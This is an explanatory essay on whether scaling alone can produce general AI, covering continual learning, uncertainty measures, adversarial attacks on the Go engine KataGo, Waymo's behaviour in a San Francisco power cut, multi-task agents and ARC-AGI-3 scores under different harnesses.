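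In the third test, which bears most directly on changing environments, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. When the friction stayed constant, performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Continued training can therefore damage a network even when its environment stays the same.

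In the failing networks, many units had become inactive and the weights had grown steadily. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. A standard penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

These results support the case for additions more than the case against neural networks, because a small change to the training method was enough to fix the problem. They are weaker evidence about the largest models. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a systematic study takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network. A very large network might have enough spare capacity to delay the problem beyond its useful life.

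### Whether context and memory can do the work

Defenders of scaling can avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed. A model with a long context can read what has changed, and an external store can hold notes between tasks. This is clearly enough for many purposes. For example, a model does not need to learn today's train times if it can look them up.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares eight methods of adapting Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to a series of tasks. Two change only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of notes. Others change the model's weights, by training on examples or by reinforcement learning.

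In one series, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent, but the biology stage removed nearly all of that gain. The weights had not changed, so the loss came from rewriting the prompt for biology. An engineer could have kept a separate prompt for each subject, but because tasks in an open environment are not labelled, someone or something would have to recognise which subject had come up.

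The most stable method in that series, SDFT, trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous one. It was the only method whose final scores were all at least as good as the untrained model's. But staying close to an earlier version also preserves its outdated information, and methods of this kind did poorly when facts changed. The test used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. Reinforcement learning adapted best to the changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

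*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that changing the prompt is not enough in most of the conditions it studied. In one exception, where an agent had to work in an environment that its own earlier actions had altered, a playbook of external notes and further training each outperformed the unadapted model at every task length, although success still declined as tasks grew longer. These results come from one fairly small model, and larger models may make better use of a prompt.

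*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a long prompt often contains a sequence of tasks, and that earlier tasks can interfere with later ones even though no weights change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how outdated documents and poor-quality entries accumulate in external memory until they dominate what the system retrieves, and argues that memory systems must therefore learn what to delete as well as what to store. If an agent's notes say both that an office closes at five and that it closes at six, a date on each note will show which is newer, but a note that became false without anyone recording the change is harder to catch.

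Writing new information into a model's weights is also only a partial solution. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but were less able to use it. Varied training examples helped them answer unfamiliar questions about the fact more than strict repetition did.

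*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to write instructions for updating its own weights from what is in its context. Training rewards the model for absorbing the current material and penalises it for forgetting earlier material. This applies meta-learning to continual learning. It also makes scale and additions harder to distinguish, because researchers had to add the procedure but can then scale it like any other training.

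Context and memory can supply some of the needed abilities, but as of 2026 nobody has settled how many. *Continual Learning in Transition* treats it as an open question which abilities belong in the weights, which in an external memory and which only in the context.

### Choosing what to experience

A model trained on text learns from data that people gathered for their own purposes, and more data of this kind will leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a hall has two switches, only one of them wired to the lamp, and the residents always flip both together. Someone who watches them can predict perfectly when the lamp will be on, but more watching won't reveal which switch controls it, whereas flipping one switch alone will.

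Choosing what data to collect also saves effort when passive observation would eventually work. Suppose one of a cable's 1,024 segments is broken, and a test at any of the 1,023 joints shows which side of it the break is on. An engineer who tests the middle joint, then the middle of the half that contains the break, and so on, finds the break in 10 tests. If the joints are picked at random, it takes about 1,500 tests on average, because the engineer has to wait until the joints on both sides of the break have been picked. Exploration, in the sense of choosing what data to learn from, matters more as the number of possibilities grows.

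AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, draws on robotics to make the same case. It argues that an agent that only observes the world through text or video cannot learn to make decisions and act for itself. Such an agent typically learns correlations, while one that acts can test and revise its beliefs about causes. The report says that having a body is sufficient for this ability but not strictly necessary, so an agent that experiments in software might acquire it too.

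The claim about passive observers is too strong if it includes text. People have written down the results of many experiments and the methods they used. A model could learn from an electrician's manual to flip one switch at a time. It cannot learn the result for this hall from old text, so it still has to act, but it may need much less practice than a learner starting from nothing.

Reinforcement learning now gives language models experience of their own, and Google DeepMind's AdA had already learned to experiment with hidden rules. These advances provide part of the proposed addition, but people still defined the range of tasks AdA practised on.

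Research on *open-endedness* aims to remove that limit. By one common definition, a process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Random static doesn't qualify because the observer learns nothing from it, and neither does a repeated lesson, because it soon stops being new. A system that kept inventing new and learnable problems would extend its own training, which would partly answer Lehman and colleagues' complaint that researchers choose the distribution of tasks. It would still need a way to tell which of these problems resemble anything in the world.

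The limited supply of text gives developers a practical reason to want such systems. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality, public, human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope that synthetic data can replace it. Learning from experience has the advantage that the answers come from the world, but it can be slow and dangerous, as it would be for a forager who tested an unknown mushroom by eating it.

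Learning from experience also depends on continual learning. Dohare and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour determines its data, so the data shift as the agent learns, even in a stable environment. Their ant lost the ability to walk while it was learning from its own experience.

### Two coins with the same probability

An agent needs some indication of how little it knows before it can decide whether to gather more evidence. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. They want models to use *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

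A learner that starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely will give a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses a 0.5 probability of landing heads next. It will give the same probability to a coin that has never been tossed. If it reports only that probability, nobody can tell from the report which coin has been tested.

The Bayesian reply is that the learner knows more than it has reported. It holds a distribution over the possible biases, and the spread of that distribution records its ignorance. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, with $m = (h+1)/(n+2)$ as the predicted chance of heads, the standard deviation is

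$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

This is about 0.016 for the first coin, which has been tested, and 0.29 for the second. Because of this difference, if each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the learner's prediction moves only to 0.505 for the first coin but to 0.92 for the second.

Someone who trusts scaling can add that a language model gives probabilities to whole sequences as well as single tokens, and that these can carry the same information. For the untested coin, the ideal predictor gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1 in 11. For the tested coin, it gives about 1 in 980. A model that has learned to predict sequences well has therefore learned the difference between the coins, without a separate component for ignorance. Real models may not do this reliably, given Falck and colleagues' evidence that the models' predictions are not consistently Bayesian.

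Manchingal and colleagues accept that Bayesian models with priors over priors can represent epistemic uncertainty, but say that they need a great deal of computation in large or open-ended problems. They also object that using a prior assumes knowledge the learner does not have. For example, a learner who knows nothing about a coin could give equal weight to every possible value of the chance of heads, which makes the probability of heads on a single toss 1/2. The learner could just as well give equal weight to every possible value of the chance of two heads in a row, which makes that same probability 2/3. The paper cites Jeffreys' prior as one that changes with the description in this way, but this is a poor example because Harold Jeffreys designed it to avoid the problem.

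Their preferred tools include the *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that the learner keeps without choosing one. Under one simple rule, the set includes every prior equivalent to having already seen two tosses, from two tails to two heads. For the untested coin, the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range narrows to between 0.499 and 0.501. The width of the range shows how much the learner does not know, and a cautious agent can refuse bets that would be bad anywhere within it.

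This doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because someone still has to choose two imaginary tosses instead of twenty. It also doesn't help if somebody replaces the tested coin. The interval from 0.499 to 0.501 will then be precise but wrong, just as a narrow Bayesian distribution would be. Second-order uncertainty helps when a learner can't assign a probability to an event, but not when it hasn't considered the event.

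The practical evidence comes mainly from image recognition. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a network that can assign weight to a set of classes without dividing it among them. Given a blurred photograph, it might put 0.7 on "cat or dog", 0.2 on "cat" and 0.1 on "dog". The probability of a cat is then between 0.2 and 0.9, and splitting the shared weight evenly gives a working estimate of 0.55. The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of classes, and ten classes have 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them.

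Manchingal and colleagues compared this network and three related designs with four established methods. The new designs were better at recognising images from outside the training data, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In another test on photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, an ordinary network was very confident in its wrong answers, and the new one was less confident. The group was testing its own designs, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. Manchingal's thesis also adapts the method to the language model Llama 2, assigning weights to sets of candidates for each token.

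An agent that becomes less confident when it meets something unfamiliar has a reason to stop or investigate, which is what the forager with the unknown mushroom needed. Better measures of ignorance would therefore make the other two additions more useful.

### What researchers expected in 2025

The AAAI panel also surveyed the research community. In the results, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a finding about language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

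The survey had 475 respondents in total. About 67 per cent worked or studied mainly at a university, 19 per cent were mainly affiliated with a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and about 55 per cent answered on reasoning and 31 per cent on robotics and embodiment. The 76 per cent is therefore a share of those who chose to answer about AGI, and they may not be typical of the field.

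The survey shows that doubt about scale was widespread among these researchers, but not that the doubt was justified. It also came before much of the shift towards large-scale reinforcement learning, so respondents may have had a different training method in mind from the one developers use now. A defender of scaling could add that few respondents had trained the largest models, though a sceptic could reply that the people who have done so usually work for companies that sell them and may be biased.

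Those who wanted additions did not all want the same ones. Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasoned at a human level. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, describes one such combination, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks that it makes logical sense. This check would catch contradictions, but it would help less with a mistaken prediction that is consistent with everything the system knows, such as a turkey's expectation of food on the day it is killed.

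### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement is about labels. Amodei counts reinforcement learning in many environments as more scaling, while others would call it an addition that people designed. But the positions also lead to different expectations about what systems will do:

| Question | Scale is enough | A closed-world system cannot get there | Scale needs additions |
|---|---|---|---|
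| Does a larger single-domain system cope better with unfamiliar cases? | Yes, if its data are varied enough | Only with cases that resemble its data | Yes, until the domain changes after training |
| Can a model work out unfamiliar rules? | Yes, and better as it grows | Only rules close to those it trained on | Yes, if it can experiment and keep what it learns |
| Does it notice a change that nobody announces? | Yes, after training on many kinds of change | Not reliably, if the kind of change is new | Only if it can tell when its knowledge no longer applies |
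| Does it weigh evidence and look for more? | Yes, as prediction and reinforcement learning improve | Only among explanations its training prepared it for | It may weigh evidence well but needs practice in seeking it |

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score higher on benchmarks, so the informative result would be whether they also improve on truly new tasks. The researchers say no one has yet worked out how to design a test that distinguishes such improvement from skilful interpolation between familiar cases.

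Researchers would also need to vary scale and additions independently to separate their effects. If a small model with a better memory beats a much larger one without it, the memory explains the advantage. But if the gap closes as the model without it grows, the memory was a substitute for scale.

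## What scaling did for Go engines, driving systems and multi-task agents

Go engines come closest to a pure test of the first reading of scaling, in which developers enlarge a system for a single domain. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. By 2022 its training had used the equivalent of one data-centre GPU running for more than 15,000 days. Go is also a closed game with fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, so surprises can come only from positions the program has rarely or never encountered.

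In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The network in KataGo, a Go engine, takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimated chance of winning. A search procedure then uses these outputs to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

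### An opponent trained to find the flaw

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a program this strong on average is also strong in its worst cases. They trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then later versions with more search. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no direct access to its weights.

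The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation and found a different weakness, which also worked against the unpatched version:

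| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. This roughly 2,400-fold increase in search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games.

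The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo is extremely overconfident in these positions. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its game records and used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the flaw is not limited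 to one network or one memorised sequence of moves.

### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

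Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at greater length, along with two others. The May 2024 version of KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training as the version from a year earlier. A new adversary, using a bigger and more oblong ring, still won 56 per cent of games against the newer version at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe.

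For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network design. KataGo's network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring of stones. They trained a Go program of about top human strength on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against its own style of play gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

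KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work. Rings are rare in self-play, and they vary in an enormous number of ways, including their size, the space inside them and the strength of nearby groups. The network learns ordinary fights between large groups well, but too little of that skill carries over to rings. Human players handle the variations easily. Critics of scaling expect this kind of failure, and it occurred without any change in the rules.

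Another adversary exposed a different fault, in how KataGo handled the "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule blocked the recapture. The developer found that the network's output in these positions did not change when he changed the superko setting. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so his best guess is that the network had generalised too far.

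### How far the Go result reaches

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Finding it took an opponent optimised to exploit KataGo. Little in an open environment is optimised to find an agent's weaknesses, so the adversary's win rate doesn't show how often KataGo would fail in ordinary play. Someone who could play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion might find comparable flaws.

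However, a human champion who lost one large ring of stones would watch for the next, while KataGo's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while the adversary is still learning, which would be a form of continual learning. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Neither study measured how the weakness changes when only the network's size increases, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper network would be free of it.

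A match in July 2026 provides little evidence about how KataGo handles unfamiliar positions, though it is easily confused with these results. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after months of studying it. He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, and his estimated chance of winning was already 99 per cent at the start of the third game. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* describes him winning that game by building territory and avoiding complicated fights. He had said beforehand that nobody could currently beat such programs on even terms, and KataGo remains superhuman in normal play.

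Scaling produced enormous skill in Go, but that skill did not extend to every kind of position, even though KataGo had practised under the same rules from the start. It is therefore risky to infer from a system's high average performance that it will cope with rare cases.

### Waymo's safety record

Driving is also a single task, but it takes place in an open environment. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest body of evidence considered here. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

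Over those miles, the cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. That is about 180 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 1,020. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95 per cent lower. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the types of road where it operates but excluding freeways. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file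 with the regulator, and it publishes a list of them so that others can check the result.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars' record is therefore strong evidence about driving in those areas, including handling surprises there, but much weaker evidence about driving elsewhere.

Crash rates also don't measure how often a car stops because its software cannot determine what to do. Such stops seldom injure anyone, so a system can improve its crash record by stopping whenever it is uncertain. Stopping is often right for one car on a quiet street, but it can be wrong when hundreds of cars do it at once.

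### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after a large power cut, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the cut. Sometimes, a car sends staff a request to confirm its choice before going ahead. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution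 in its early days, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and resumed the next day. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of public records obtained by Fast Company, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times on the day of the pause. People had to clear about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

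Comparing the 1,600 stops with the 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because a car could wait several minutes at a junction and then cross it successfully. But there were too many stops to be explained by a few faulty cars.

Remote staff can be an adequate safeguard for robotaxis on ordinary days and still be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 remote staff, and each question takes a minute to answer, so the staff can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car drives for two hours between questions, the staff receive about 400 an hour and cars hardly wait. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask a question after every ten minutes of driving. Even if questions still take a minute each, the 800 cars share 1,200 answers an hour, so each car gets one every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes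 and stands still for the other thirty.

The safeguard depends on cars becoming uncertain at different times, but the power cut caused this to happen all at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent.

A human driver who has passed three dark junctions and rows of unlit windows will conclude that the power is out and expect the next signal to be dark too. Waymo supplied that conclusion from outside by sending its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters. This may well work for the next power cut, but the engineers, rather than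 the driving system, noticed what had gone wrong and made the change, much as someone might give the coin learner a hypothesis about swapped coins after the swap.

### Who handles the uncertainty

No published figure divides the credit for Waymo's record between the driving model and everything around it. The power cut at least shows what the parts do:

| Part of the system | What it contributes | What happened in the power cut |
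|---|---|---|
| Maps and service areas | Settle the road layout before the trip starts | The layout was still correct, but the signals were dead |
| Driving software and sensors | Detect other road users and choose a path | Got cars across thousands of dark junctions, often without help |
| Fallback rules | Say what to do in a known kind of fault, or when unsure | The four-way stop worked at many junctions, but stopping blocked others |
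| Remote staff | Answer questions the car cannot settle | Could not keep up |
| Company managers | Decide when the cars should not run at all | Paused the service after several hours |

In ordinary traffic, the software has to handle most situations itself, because maps don't show how other people will move and a remote worker cannot react in time to a cyclist who swerves. The low crash rate is good evidence that it handles this everyday uncertainty well. In rarer events, the system relies more on people. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told reporters that remote staff exist for the moments when the system does not respond as it should. She called for rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

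The fleet has grown since then, from about 2,500 cars to more than 4,000, but unusual events have continued to stop it. In July 2026, during holiday gridlock in San Francisco, idling robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, a storm flooded streets in the city. Several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). GSMinfo reports that the mayor's office now considers the cars good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and keeps them away from large events.

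These reports do not show that the cars are getting worse at handling surprises, because a larger fleet meets more of them and only the failures make news. Refusing to enter deep water is sensible, since many human drivers have drowned by driving into it. Still, each event called for a different response, and people had to decide what it should be. More miles have made the everyday risks of driving familiar, but the company still handles many of the unusual events.

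Driving systems can now include models trained on broad images and text, which makes them harder to classify. Such a car still has a narrow task, but its model may have learned from text what a power cut does to a city. A system trained only on driving data would have to learn this on the road. If the car with the broader model handled the next blackout better, that would not support the first reading of scaling, because the useful knowledge would have come from outside the driving domain.

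### Many tasks in one network

Another way to scale a narrow system is to train it on more narrow tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, including video games and robot control, using the same weights for every task. They converted text, images and actions into one sequence of tokens, so the network could process a game or a robot's movements much as a language model processes a sentence.

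Gato was small by today's standards, with 1.2 billion parameters, and training on many tasks gave it little ability to take on new ones. According to *REGENT* (2024), it struggled to transfer to an Atari game it had not trained on, even after further training on that game, and regardless of which data it had trained on first. Gato's developers attributed its inability to learn a new task from examples in its context partly to the context being too short to hold enough of them.

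Its successor for robot arms, *RoboCat* (2023), trained on 240 tasks and could learn more, but each new real-world task required 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by a person operating the robot. The trained system then generated more training data for the next version. This method is useful for teaching a robot more tasks, but a robot in an open environment cannot rely on having a hundred demonstrations of each unexpected situation.

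Combining narrow tasks might still produce generalisation, despite Gato's weak transfer. Raventós and colleagues' transformer needed about 16,000 training tasks before it handled new ones well, even though each task was a simple weighted sum. Gato had only 604 tasks, of very different kinds. Its training also did not reward adaptation, unlike that of Google DeepMind's AdA.

Size was not the decisive factor either. REGENT, an agent that looks up relevant recorded examples and uses them as context, has 139 million parameters, less than an eighth as many as Gato. Its developers report that it clearly outperformed an open-source version of Gato with 193 million parameters, despite training on about a tenth as much data. The comparison is their own, but the result is what we would expect if the case for additions is right, because access to the right examples made up for a smaller network.

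More recent agents often start from a model that has already trained on broad data. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents one such agent, which is built on a language model and acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Such an agent can enter a new game already knowing that keys open doors and that fire burns. If it then does well, practice in other games may have taught it how to turn that knowledge into movements, but the knowledge came largely from broad pre-training. It would therefore be a mistake to credit its success to the combination of narrow tasks.

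Combining tasks can still improve performance. *SEAgent* (2025) describes agents that learn to operate computer programs by trial and error. Training one agent on all the programs at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained a single model on the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise on all the programs. This model outperformed the specialists' combined results. However, the gain came on programs the specialists had already mastered, so it is evidence that skills reinforce one another within familiar software, not that the model can work out an unfamiliar program.

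## Working out an unfamiliar environment in the ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting, so the games test the ability to work out something unfamiliar more directly than a Go match or a list of mastered tasks does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the full test in March 2026. The two earlier ARC-AGI tests required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) that by February 2026 the best model had scored above 96 per cent on the first and 84.6 per cent on the second.

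### How a game works

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the actions include up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

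The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers relied only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". A language model receives the grid as text, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

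One of the public games has the code name BP35. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, list four of its rules:

- If the cell to the left is clear, pressing left moves the player one cell left.
- If a solid block is to the left, pressing left does not move the player sideways.
- If gravity points up and the cell above is clear, the player moves up.
- Clicking a green support removes it.

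A newcomer sees only coloured shapes and does not know which one is the player. Pressing left and watching what moves shows which shape is the player and suggests a first rule, that pressing left moves the player left. Running into a block reveals a second, that blocks stop the player. The newcomer may then notice that the player rises whenever nothing is overhead, and that a green cell disappears when clicked. These two rules seem separate, but the newcomer can combine them to move around by clicking a green cell that is holding the player down, which lets the player rise.

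Players sometimes guess wrong. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when the game did not respond as expected. A player here has to come up with explanations and then choose actions that would tell them apart, whereas the coin learner had no way to think of a swap.

### What counts as a good score

The score measures how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

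$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. One that takes 100 would score 1 per cent, but the foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so this agent would be cut off at 50 and score nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and an agent that completes only the first two can score at most 20 per cent. The limit of 1.15 lets a fast level offset a slightly slow one, but no game can score above 100 per cent.

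Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The score therefore rewards learning from little evidence, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, but it doesn't reward working with little computation. Wang's definition requires both.

The baseline comes from members of the public who had never seen the games. Ten people tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked those who completed it by the number of actions they took and used the middle person as the baseline, or whichever of the middle two took more actions. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

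The often-quoted claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but an average well below 100 is unsurprising because the baseline for each level excludes people who did not complete it.

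### From under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It tests companies' models on half of the hidden games, and official scores come only from those. The April 2026 revision of its paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the next models lower scores than Opus 4.6, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

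Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two tests used the same set of games but different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

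Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8. That is still a very large gain. In the same article, Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, says there is not enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

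### What each harness remembers

Models like Astra write private reasoning before they reply. The foundation's Standard harness discards that reasoning after each action, so the model has only the notes in its replies and a record of recent play. OpenAI says that with this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn because it had access to its past moves but not the plans behind them.

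The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before finishing it, along with the record of the earlier levels that had taught it the rules.

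Unlike the first harness, the second, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between actions, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the conversation grows too long, the harness also uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it.

OpenAI had tried the same two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, using the 25 public games. The settings raised the score from 13.3 per cent to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's text output to about a sixth. The 38.3 per cent is not comparable with the official 7.8 per cent, because the public games are easier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but that a harness built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed. The foundation now intends to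 publish results from both harnesses.

Astra's results also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

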